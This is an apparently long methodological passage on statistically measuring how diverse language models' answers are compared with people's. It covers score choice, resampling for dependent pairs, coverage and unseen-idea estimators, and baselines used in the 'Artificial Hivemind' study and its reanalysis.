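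The choice of score can reverse a finding about how similar models are to one another. With a new prompt to write as a poet known for startling imagery, between-model effective rank rose by 26% on average, but between-model Rao's Q, calculated from the rescaled vectors, rose for only one of the twelve topics. The models' average answers had spread into more directions without moving further apart overall. Total diversity increased by both scores, but the increase was 30% by Rao's Q and 175% by effective rank, so a percentage increase in diversity is hard to interpret unless the study names the score.

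### Choosing scores before seeing the results

No single score answers every question about a pool.

| Question | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How different are two answers likely to be? | Mean pairwise distance | Confuses a few distant ideas with many closer ones |
| How many ideas are there, allowing for how common each is? | Effective number of clusters | Depends on how the answers are grouped |
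| How varied are the answers if there is no clear way to group them? | Vendi Score | Depends on the embedding model's scale of similarity |
| In how many directions do the answers vary? | Centred effective rank | Ignores how large the differences are |
| Do models repeat themselves, or do they repeat one another? | Within-model and between-model Rao's Q | Needs repeated answers from each model |

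When comparing people with models, mean pairwise distance is still worth reporting because it is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier studies. But a study should also report an effective number, either of clusters or from the Vendi Score. If people score higher on both, neither a few extreme ideas nor a scattering of near-identical ones is likely to explain the result. If the mean distances are equal but people have a higher Vendi Score, that would suggest that people's answers vary in more ways. Friedman and Dieng add that the Vendi Score needs a separate measure of quality. So do the other scores, because gibberish can be very diverse.

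Researchers should choose their scores before they see the results. Otherwise, with 21 measures and several embedding models available, they could find one that favours almost any conclusion, even unintentionally. Jo and Raghavan registered four measures of wording alongside their seven embedding models, and judged their hypotheses by the overall pattern. They found that writing with AI made people's texts significantly more alike in 19 of 28 embedding-based tests. If they had picked one embedding model after seeing the results, they could have reported either a clear effect or none in some comparisons.

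Testing several embedding models does not show whether a result depends on the summary score. Jo and Raghavan used seven embedding models but averaged the similarities from each, so pools like A and B would tie under any model that gave them the similarities in the example. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which tests ways of making models debate one another to produce ideas, the preferred method came first with all five embedding models, but that check used only the Vendi Score. A stronger plan would name one embedding model and one score as the main test, then list in advance a second embedding model and a score of a different kind as checks.

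## Pool size, sampling error and dependent pairs

A difference between two diversity scores may partly reflect which people and models happened to take part. A study of 102 people gives 5,151 pairs of answers per prompt, but these reduce this sampling error less than 5,151 independent pairs would, because each person's answer appears in 101 of them. With seven models, if one model's answer is off topic, six of the 21 distances will probably be unusually large.

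### Why a t-test on pairs overstates the evidence

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare the brain activity of every pair of people watching the same film. Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III*, describe it with an equation that also suits distances between answers:

$$d_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average distance, *a*ᵢ is the amount by which responder *i*'s answer tends to be further than average from everyone else's, and *e*ᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. Two distances that involve the same responder share an *a* term, so they are correlated. This correlation, ρ, ranges from 0, if no responder is generally more unusual than any other, to 0.5, if each distance depends only on how unusual the two responders are.

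The mean pairwise distance is a U-statistic, which here means an average over every possible pair in a sample. Its expected value is the same for any number of responders, but its sampling error is not. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, give the variance of such an average for *n* responders:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)/2}$$

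The second term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the first shrinks only as the number of responders grows, so the first is usually larger in a large pool. Going from 102 people to 408 gives 16 times as many pairs but only halves the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error.

A t-test on the pairs assumes they are independent, so it divides the variance of a single distance by the number of pairs. The correct variance is 1 + 2ρ(*n* − 2) times as large. The table gives the square root of this factor, which is the ratio of the correct standard error to the t-test's.

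| Correlation ρ | 7 models, 21 pairs | 102 people, 5,151 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.29 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 |

The ρ of about 0.29 comes from real outputs of 38 models, which Tieman and Markou compared by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. Differences between individual models accounted for 58.6% of the variance in the ranked distances, which implies this value, but ρ may be different for cosine distances between embeddings.

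Simulations in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), a paper on statistics for paired data, confirm that the problem grows with the sample. With a correlation of one third, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 42% of the time with 50 participants and 29% with 200.

Wenger and Kenett ran t-tests on pairs, so their p-values are too small, but their main result probably still holds. Their gap of 0.279 on Alternative Uses and effect size of 2.2 imply a standard deviation of about 0.127 for single distances. If both groups have that standard deviation, the gap for one prompt is about five standard errors at a ρ of 0.29 and four at the maximum of 0.5. The gap of 0.142 for one-word uses is less certain. It is about 2.5 and 2.0 standard errors at the same two values of ρ, and with seven models it must be roughly 2.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level.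 Averaging over five objects would help somewhat, but recruiting more people would not, because nearly all of the error comes from having only seven models.

### Resampling people, models and prompts

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing the responders at random. For seven models, a researcher draws seven times, allowing repeats, and computes the mean distance across every pair of draws. The researcher does the same for the people and subtracts one mean from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the gap.

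Drawing responders rather than pairs is essential. In the simulations above, it raised the share of intervals that contained the true value to between 90% and 94%.

Repeated draws can pair a list with itself, at a distance of 0. Any two of the seven draws are the same model with probability 1/7, so including these self-pairs lowers the mean distance by about 14% on average. In Wenger and Kenett's main comparison, this would lower the models' mean from 0.459 to 0.393 but the people's only from 0.738 to 0.731, because two draws from 102 people are rarely the same person. The gap would grow from 0.279 to 0.337, so the mistake would bias the comparison towards the conclusion that people are more diverse.

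The remedy is to drop the self-pairs, as *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) recommends for brain data. Tieman and Markou did this with their 38 models. In 300 simulations with no real association, their 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, below the intended 5%.

Even a correct bootstrap is rough with seven models, since each resample contains only 4.6 different models on average. Leaving out each model in turn helps check whether a single model produces the result. Models from the same company may also resemble one another, so Patel and colleagues balance model families when they resample.

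The researcher should resample prompts too, because a study may happen to use objects on which models agree unusually closely. If the same people answer every prompt, the researcher should draw people once per repetition and keep each person's answers together. Drawing people separately for each of five prompts would treat 102 people as 510.

### Shuffling labels and modelling responders

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The researcher puts the 102 people and seven models into one list, labels seven responders "model" at random, and computes the difference between the mean distances within the two new groups. This requires the distances between people and models as well as those within each original group. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

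Shuffling labels over pairs breaks the links between distances that share a responder, and Nastase and colleagues warn that this produces more false positives. Tohka, Pollick and colleagues tested both methods on matched groups that they assumed did not differ, and in *Comparing fMRI inter-subject correlations between groups* (2018) they also recommend shuffling people. A small p-value shows that people and models are not interchangeable responders, but the bootstrap interval is still needed to show how large the gap might be.

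A mixed model instead fits the equation for *d*ᵢⱼ directly, estimating both the average distance and how much responders vary. It can include other influences, such as the prompt or the length of the answers. Chen and colleagues enter every pair twice, once in each order, because standard software treats the first and second members of a pair as different kinds of responder. They also note that the degrees of freedom for the significance tests are hard to determine.

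A statistical model must account for everything that recurs in the data. *What and Whose Knowledge?* used one to estimate that language models made 656 more effective claims per topic, plus or minus 34, when they could draw on retrieved web pages. The analysis allowed for differences between language models but not between topics, although the benefit varied considerably by country. The uncertainty for new topics is therefore probably larger than the reported margin.

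Doshi and Hauser, and later Dong and Yakura, used centroid similarity, which gives each responder one score and so avoids the huge number of pairs. These scores are still not fully independent, because each responder also contributes to the average used to score everyone else. Nastase and colleagues report that t-tests on such scores give results close to those of permutation tests when comparing two groups, though they add that validation is continuing. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that t-tests within a single group produce too many false positives.

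### Which models and prompts a result covers

A study with many prompts can avoid the problem of dependent pairs by reducing each prompt to one value per group. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) did this for 390 prompts in 13 languages, with 50 answers from each of 23 models and about three human answers per prompt. The researchers averaged the similarities for each prompt, then tested the differences between models and people across prompts. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

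The same method would be weak with Wenger and Kenett's five objects. A permutation test on five differences has only 32 possible combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.0625, even if model responses were far less varied than human responses on every object.

How far a result generalizes depends on what the researcher resamples. The test that Davey and colleagues used supports conclusions about similar prompts but not about other models, because the same 23 models answered every prompt.

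| The conclusion is about | What to resample |
|---|---|
| These models on these prompts | People, and repeated answers from each model |
| These models on similar prompts | People, repeated answers and prompts |
| Similar models on similar prompts | People, models and prompts |

A study with one answer per model cannot estimate the error for the first kind of conclusion, because it cannot separate a model's usual behaviour from chance variation between sessions.

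Conclusions about models in general are the hardest to justify. Researchers choose models for their popularity or availability, and no one has defined a population of all models from which to draw a random sample. An interval from resampling seven models released in 2024 gives little information about models released in 2026. Similarly, 102 Prolific participants can represent similar Prolific users much better than they can represent people in general.

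### Scores that change with pool size

Mean pairwise distance is well suited to pools of different sizes. Davey and colleagues explain that having 50 answers from a model and three from people affects how much each prompt's value varies, but not its expected value. They avoided a common measure of vocabulary, the number of different word sequences divided by the total number, because that ratio falls as a pool grows.

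Centroid similarity does depend on pool size, because averaging more answers cancels more of their differences. Suppose a shared topic part and an independent part each make up half of every answer's squared length, so that any two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.5. One answer's cosine similarity with the average of *m* others is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5+0.5/m}}$$

This is 0.50 for one other answer, 0.67 for ten and 0.70 for a hundred. A larger pool seems less diverse, although its answers differ from one another just as much as those in a smaller pool.

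Other scores change in the opposite direction. The table below gives several of them for two pools in which every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.5.

| Score | 7 answers | 102 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.429 | 0.495 |
| Centroid similarity | 0.655 | 0.704 |
| Vendi Score | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| Graph entropy | 12.5 | 470.7 |

A comparison of Vendi Scores for seven models and 102 people would therefore be meaningless. The simplest solution is subsampling, in which the researcher draws seven people at random, computes their score, repeats this thousands of times and compares the average with the models' score. The results also show how often seven people are as alike as the seven models.

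### Matching coverage instead of size

When a study counts ideas, comparing pools of equal size can still mislead. *What and Whose Knowledge?* explains that the same number of answers may include nearly all of a repetitive model's ideas but only some of a more varied model's. Equal samples then understate the difference between the models.

Coverage measures how complete a sample is. It is the probability that the next answer from the same source would contain an idea already in the pool. Ideas that occur only once are evidence of low coverage, because they suggest that many similarly rare ideas have not appeared yet. If *f*₁ ideas occur once and *f*₂ occur twice among *n* answers, the study estimates coverage as

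$$1-\frac{(n-1)\,f_1^{2}}{n\,\bigl(2f_2+(n-1)f_1\bigr)}$$

Suppose 50 people suggest uses for a brick. Fifteen ideas occur once, five occur twice, three occur three times, and "doorstop" occurs 16 times. The estimated coverage is 0.70, so about three in ten further people would suggest something new. If a model gives 50 answers in which three ideas occur once and two occur twice, its estimated coverage is 0.94.

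Rarefaction randomly removes answers to make samples comparable. Here, the researcher would remove model answers until their coverage also fell to 0.70, then compare the effective numbers of ideas. *What and Whose Knowledge?* did this with claims from 27 models on 155 topics. Web search results averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The search results often had lower coverage than the models' answers even before rarefaction, so their true lead is probably larger.

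Another option is to correct the score for ideas that the sample missed. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that entropy calculated from ten answers is too low on average, judging by estimates from 100 answers. They tested a correction known as the Chao–Shen estimator:

$$-\sum_i \frac{Cp_i\ln(Cp_i)}{1-(1-Cp_i)^n}$$

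*p*ᵢ is the observed share of idea *i*, and *C* is the estimated coverage, in its simpler form 1 − *f*₁/*n*. Multiplying by *C* leaves some probability for unseen ideas. The denominator is the chance that an idea this common would appear in the sample, so dividing by it gives rare ideas extra weight to account for similarly rare ideas that did not appear.

Suppose ten people give "doorstop" four times, "hammer" twice and four other ideas once each. The uncorrected effective number of ideas is 5.0. Coverage is 0.6, and the correction raises the effective number to 8.9.

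The correction reduced the error for all five models on all four sets of questions that McCabe and colleagues tested. However, those questions had factual answers, and creative prompts may have many more rare answers. If every answer is different, which could easily happen with ten people, estimated coverage is zero and the correction fails. The method in *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which combines coverage with how similar the answers are, helped most with the smallest samples.

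### Estimating ideas not yet seen

The same counts can predict how many new ideas further answers would contain. If *n*ₛ ideas occur exactly *s* times, the Good–Toulmin estimate for a further *t* times as many answers is

$$tn_1-t^2n_2+t^3n_3-\cdots$$

After the first 50 uses for a brick, another 50 answers are predicted to add 15 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 12 new ideas.

The four terms on the left stand for ideas that occur once, twice, three times and 16 times. For another 100 answers, *t* is 2 and the last term becomes −2¹⁶, so the prediction is −65,502 new ideas. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate works well for *t* up to 1 but can become unstable above that.

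Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use a smoothed version that gives less weight to common ideas and ignores those that occur more than *k* times:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{k} -(-t)^s\,P\!\left(\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(k,\tfrac{1}{t+1}\right)\ge s\right)n_s$$

The probability is the chance of at least *s* successes in *k* trials, each with a 1/(*t* + 1) chance of success. When *k* is 6, the prediction is a plausible 22 new ideas in another 100 uses for a brick.

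To measure diversity, Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 1,000 times to name an application of language models, and another 1,000 times to invent a dream job. They treated two answers as the same idea if their embeddings were closer than a set threshold. They then estimated how many ideas would appear in 100 times as many further answers.

| Model, applications prompt | Ideas observed | Estimated total |
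|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 696 | 3,013 |
| Mistral 7B | 658 | 3,155 |
| GPT-4o | 165 | 714 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 48 |

For most models, the observed ideas were about 23% of the estimated total on both prompts. Because this share was similar across most models, using the estimates changed their order very little, though Mistral 7B overtook Claude.

The totals themselves are uncertain. Li and colleagues checked their method by hiding some answers and predicting what they contained, and the predictions were accurate. But the check covered only theorems and diseases, and it predicted at most three times as many further answers as were left visible, while the totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. They chose 100 partly because the estimates for theorems levelled off at around 80, but the formula makes estimates level off with any data. With *k* at 6, the weight on ideas that occur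 once approaches 6 as *t* grows, and the weight on those that occur twice approaches −15, so the estimate must level off even if the model could produce many more ideas.

Estimates of coverage and unseen ideas also depend on how well the researcher groups the answers. If "prop a door open" and "doorstop" are put in separate groups, one repeated idea is counted as two ideas that each occur once, which lowers estimated coverage and raises the estimated number of unseen ideas. This error could distort the estimates more for models that word the same idea in many ways than for people.

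## Choosing a baseline: how similar are different answers to the same prompt?

A precise estimate of similarity does not show whether answers are unusually alike. Suppose a hundred answers to one prompt have an average cosine similarity of 0.8. This would be surprising for "Write a sentence where the last word is 'apple'", which allows thousands of unrelated sentences. It would be less surprising for a request to rephrase "Fingers crossed that everything goes well", because most people would probably choose from a few stock phrases. The similarity score also depends on the embedding model.

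A study therefore needs a baseline, the similarity to expect if the effect under study were absent. The largest study of similarity among language models used a weak baseline. A later reanalysis found that a stricter one removes much of the apparent effect, but not all.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

To test models on real requests to chatbots, Jiang and colleagues started with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They kept harmless English requests of 15 to 200 characters, then used GPT-4o to select those that many different answers would satisfy. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 prompts, more than half of which are requests for creative writing.

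To check the selection, 86 people judged 100 of the prompts, with three people per prompt. The majority considered 89 of them open-ended. The judges differed widely on how many reasonable answers a prompt allowed. About 35% of their judgements were "more than 20", but 19% were "fewer than 3", so some agreement among models is to be expected.

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 prompts to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each prompt. Their main analysis covers 25 of the models. They used a temperature of 1.0, embedded the answers with text-embedding-3-small, and, for each model and prompt, averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers. This average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the model-prompt combinations.

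That percentage depends on the choice of models and threshold. Across all the models, the average exceeded 0.9 in 34% of pools, 0.8 in 70% and 0.7 in 86%. The share of pools with an average above 0.8 ranged from 20% for a very small Qwen2 model to 92% for Qwen-Max, both made by Alibaba.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity was 0.81 between answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from an American and a Chinese company, and 0.88 between two answers from GPT-4o. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They called the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could make human thought more uniform.

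They also compared the more open prompts, which at least one judge thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, with the rest. The average similarity was 0.800 for the more open prompts and 0.837 for the others. The difference may be small because models make little use of the extra freedom, or because cosine similarity depends more on the shared topic than on the ideas.

### Answers to unrelated prompts

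Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different prompts as a baseline. Most of these pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 of the original models. The median similarity was 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that any sensible answers would score above this baseline. The baseline compares unrelated answers, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people's answers to the same prompt would also score much higher, because they would be about the same subject and in the same language. A high score relative to this baseline shows that models stay on topic, but not that their answers contain the same ideas.

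### Different ideas about the same subject

A stricter baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another might compare it to a thief. Their similarity is an estimate of how much similarity comes from shared subject, language and tone alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5, a model that had written none of the answers, read 100 answers per prompt and label the main idea in each.

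| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different embedding groups | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

Answers with different ideas therefore often have similarities far above 0.11. For example, an answer about a river and an answer about a thief may have a similarity above 0.8.

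Neither way of finding different ideas is perfect. Grouping by embeddings tends to select pairs that are far apart in the same vectors used to measure their similarity, which would make the baseline too low. Splitting one idea into two groups would make it too high, because some pairs would then share an idea. But the results do not seem very sensitive to the number of groups. For most prompts the researchers had to choose this number, and changing it from three to eight raised the overall median only from 0.715 to 0.728.

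### The similarity that remains

Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That rate is 1.9 times the rate for answers from different embedding groups and 3.1 times the rate for answers with different labelled ideas.

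These ratios probably overstate how much of the difference comes from repeated ideas. The 61.2% refers to pairs from the same model, while nearly all the different-idea pairs combine answers from two different models. Answers from the same model may be phrased similarly even when their ideas differ.

A rough calculation shows how much repetition the figures would imply without this problem. Let *s* be the share of same-model pairs that repeat an idea, and let *b* be the share of different-idea pairs that exceed 0.8. Even if every pair with the same idea exceeded 0.8,

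$$0.612 \le s+(1-s)\,b$$

At least 43% of the pairs must repeat an idea if *b* is 0.32, and at least 52% if *b* is 0.20. If a model's own style raises *b*, the minimum is lower.

But repetition alone does not show that models' answers are less varied than people's. If half the people in a group compared time to a river, about a quarter of the human pairs would share that idea, so the similarity among human answers could also exceed the different-idea baseline.

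### How often time is a river

The claim that the time metaphors formed two clusters came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. A plot like this discards most of the differences between vectors. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted answers from the 43 models, two dimensions captured only 18% to 19% of the variation.

They then had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to, using the text alone. It labelled 2,150 original answers from the 43 models and 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models. As a check, a separate session labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the existing labels. Its main label matched one of the answer's existing labels for 96 of the original answers and all 100 new ones.

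| Time compared to | Original answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| A sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so the percentages for the new answers add up to more than 100%. Five of the 15 models wrote all the answers with several metaphors. Among the 617 new answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and 5.2% used a thief, the next most common metaphor.

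The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the labels show that the answers are even more concentrated on one idea than it implied. Two answers drawn at random from the original set would both mention a river about 81% of the time.

But time was an unusually repetitive topic. Among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, the average similarity between answers from the same model ranged from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time. When Claude assigned one main idea to each of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 23% of those about nature.

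### Models among the most similar answers

Jiang and colleagues also measured overlap between models in a way that doesn't require a similarity threshold. For each prompt, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, selected the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. If every model wrote in a distinct way, one model might supply all 50. On average, the 50 came from about eight models, which Jiang and colleagues considered evidence of convergence.

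Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this analysis lacks a reference value at the other extreme. If 50 answers were drawn at random from the pool, the expected number of models would be

$$25\left(1-\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\right)\approx 21.9$$

The fraction is the probability that a given model supplies none of the 50 answers, about 0.125. They call 21.9 a rough guide because the most similar answers are not a random draw. But 21.9 is also the right expected value if all 25 models draw their answers from the same distribution. An answer's text would then carry no information about which model wrote it, so selecting answers by text would not favour any model.

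An average of eight therefore means that the models overlap but are far from interchangeable. We can't tell from this average whether the overlap is unusually large, and a direct human comparison would be impractical because 25 people would each have to write 50 independent answers to the same prompt.

### Rewording the request

The wording of a prompt also affects the baseline, but only slightly. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, then collected answers from 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to different wordings.

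Schaeffer and colleagues changed the request in response to Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that preserving diversity requires developers to change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues had based this on the failure of min-p sampling, which excludes words much less likely than the most likely next word. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure doesn't rule out other methods that need no retraining. They also cite their earlier reanalysis of human ratings, in which min-p had no advantage in diversity over standard sampling.

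They tested five new prompts on the same 12 topics and 15 models. One added the word "creative". Three others asked for an original metaphor without clichés, inspiration from an unexpected field, or the style of a poet known for startling images. The fifth told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. Each new prompt scored higher than the plain request in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and three diversity scores.

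Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label answers to the plain, poet and "do something different" prompts to see whether the prompts produced new ideas or only new wording. Among answers that Claude matched to a recurring idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that matched no recurring idea also rose, from 20% to about 40%. These answers could be original or hard to classify.

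The new prompts made the most common idea less dominant, but it is uncertain whether they added many ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure how good the metaphors were, but their result shows that measured diversity can be raised without retraining. A human baseline must use the same prompt, because people asked for startling metaphors would probably avoid rivers too.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026, after the reanalysis appeared. They now acknowledge that random pairs are not a matched baseline, describe the two groups of time metaphors as prominent regions of the plot, and claim less strongly that training needs to change. They add that some convergence among models is statistically expected, but still argue that its effects on society deserve attention.

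### Shared style in a baseline made from model answers

Another limitation of the different-idea baseline is that models wrote all the answers in it. If models share habits of phrasing, tone or layout, those habits will make their answers look similar even when the ideas differ.

Suppose two different ideas have an average similarity of 0.60 when people write them and 0.70 when models do. A pair of model answers at 0.80 would be 0.20 above the human baseline but only 0.10 above the model baseline. Using the model baseline would therefore remove half of the difference between models and people. This might be appropriate in a study of ideas alone, but not in one about whether AI makes writing more uniform.

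Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether style affects similarity by comparing answers to unrelated prompts. The median similarity was 0.111 when the same model wrote both answers and 0.109 when different models did, so a model's own style had almost no effect. But this comparison cannot detect habits that all the models share, or show how much style matters when the topic is the same. For example, two models might both begin a metaphor with "Time is a" and end it with a short moral, but neither habit would appear in their answers about oxygen.

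Su and colleagues found that models' essays were less varied than people's in style but not in meaning. Their comparison has the same limitation, because most pairs of essays were presumably about different topics, which could have hidden an effect of style on similarity within a topic.

### Evidence from human answers

Schaeffer and colleagues note that comparing time to a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, dating back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Models that favour it might be narrowing human expression or reproducing it faithfully. If 80% of people also chose a river, the models' frequent use of it would be unremarkable, but if only 20% did, it would be strong evidence of convergence.

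A study of this one prompt could be small, since with 100 people the standard error for a share near 80% is four percentage points. It would be harder to make sure that people, not language models, write the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The closest large comparison comes from Davey and colleagues, who used prompts from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

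| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more similar to each other than answers from different people were, by 0.093 (95% interval 0.078 to 0.108). Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 had a higher average similarity than people did. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

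These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an unrelated-prompt baseline exaggerates convergence. Similarity between different models is 0.64 above the baseline of 0.11, and similarity between people is 0.547 above it. By this measure, about 85% of the apparent convergence between models also occurs between people. The estimate is only rough because it combines results from different sets of prompts.

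The average similarity between human answers, 0.657, is also below the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas from models, even though some of the people must have had the same idea. A shared style that raises the model baseline could explain this, but so could differences between the prompts. In the reanalysis, the average similarity of answers from different embedding groups ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another.

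The comparison by Davey and colleagues has other weaknesses. The models' answers were four times as long as the people's. For five of the 23 models, the researchers also embedded the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, which has no counterpart in the human text. The volunteers were writing examples for training chatbots, so they may have imitated an assistant's style. That would make their answers more alike, a bias in the opposite direction from the other two problems.

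Length also affects how much two answers can overlap in content. When Xu and Malkin asked survey participants how drone operators should handle their data, suspected AI answers mentioned a median of four themes and the others a median of one. Two answers with four themes each are more likely to share a theme than two with one each, even if the AI answers draw on a wider range of themes overall.

The baseline also depends on who writes the human answers. For *NoveltyBench* (2025), which tests whether models can give varied answers, the researchers themselves wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so they expected their answers to vary less than those of people in general. A model whose answers vary even less than theirs is therefore probably less varied than the broader population, but one whose answers vary more may still not match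 it.

The studies by Wenger and Kenett and by Dong and Yakura used better-matched human answers, but covered narrower tasks. Both found less variety among models than among people, so models are probably also less varied than people on many Infinity-Chat prompts. We can't tell how much less without human answers to those prompts.

### Choosing among the baselines

A human group can also provide a baseline for how closely models' typical answers match people's. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared completions of analogies such as "beggar is to poverty as child is to what?" The study averaged the embeddings of each group's answers and compared the averages. The similarity between people and the closest model, GPT-5-mini, was 0.825. Two random halves of the human group had an average similarity of 0.898, so the model differed from people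 more than two groups of people differed from each other.

This comparison does not measure variety, because a model could match the human average while giving almost the same answer every time. Each baseline suits a different question.

| Baseline | What it can help establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated prompts | Whether answers stay on topic | Almost any relevant answers exceed it |
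| Different ideas about the same prompt | Whether models repeat ideas | People repeat ideas too, and models' shared style can raise the baseline |
| Random draw from all models' answers | Whether models are interchangeable | Does not show how much overlap is normal |
| Two random halves of a human group | Whether models' typical answers match people's | Does not measure variety |
| Human answers to the same prompt | Whether models are more alike than people | Requires the same task and similar length |

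None of these comparisons needs a fixed threshold such as 0.8, which would be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. For 11 of the 50 prompts in the reanalysis, even answers from different embedding groups had an average similarity above 0.8. The meaning of a threshold also depends on the embedding model. The human answers that averaged 0.657 in the study by Davey and colleagues averaged 0.727 with another embedding model, BGE-M3, so the same answers would be below a threshold of 0.7 on average with one model and above it with the other.

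No similarity threshold reliably separates answers that share an idea from answers that don't. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers labelled with the same idea to pairs labelled with different ideas. For a typical prompt, a randomly chosen same-idea pair had higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-idea pair only 73% of the time.

Researchers with human answers can instead subtract the average similarity between human answers from the average similarity between model answers for each prompt, as Davey and colleagues did. They can also report how often a random pair of model answers is more similar than a random pair of human answers to the same prompt. That percentage would be 50% if the two groups had the same distribution of similarities. Unlike an average difference, it would not depend on how widely an embedding model spreads its scores.

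## How wording, length and layout affect the scores

Wording, length and layout can still affect similarity scores when models are compared with people, because the two groups may differ in how they write as well as in their ideas. Shared wording can make answers with different ideas score as similar. An embedding can also give a high similarity to two answers that readers find quite different, because it doesn't capture their length, layout and some of their details.

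*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second error. Two answers from Infinity-Chat explain what a linear graph is (a row of points joined by lines). One is long, with headings, formulas and a list of applications, and the other is short. The short answer also contradicts the long one by wrongly stating that every point, including those at the ends, has two connections. The embeddings of the two answers have a similarity of 0.852, but three readers rated them on average only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

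### Testing scores with paraphrases

One way to test whether a score responds to content or form is to vary the wording in every set of responses but the content in only some. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to write sets of differently worded replies to the same text. The workers had to vary the content in some sets and keep it similar in others. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a set with similar content included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

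Scores based on shared word sequences were poor at telling the two kinds of set apart. Neural models trained to compare sentences, including Sentence-BERT, did better, but people who rated each set's diversity did much better than any automatic score. Embedding models have improved since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

The word-based scores rose and fell with the language model's temperature setting. Since these scores respond mainly to wording, Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording of a model's replies, not their meaning. Some of the variety that later studies produced by raising the temperature may therefore be rewording.

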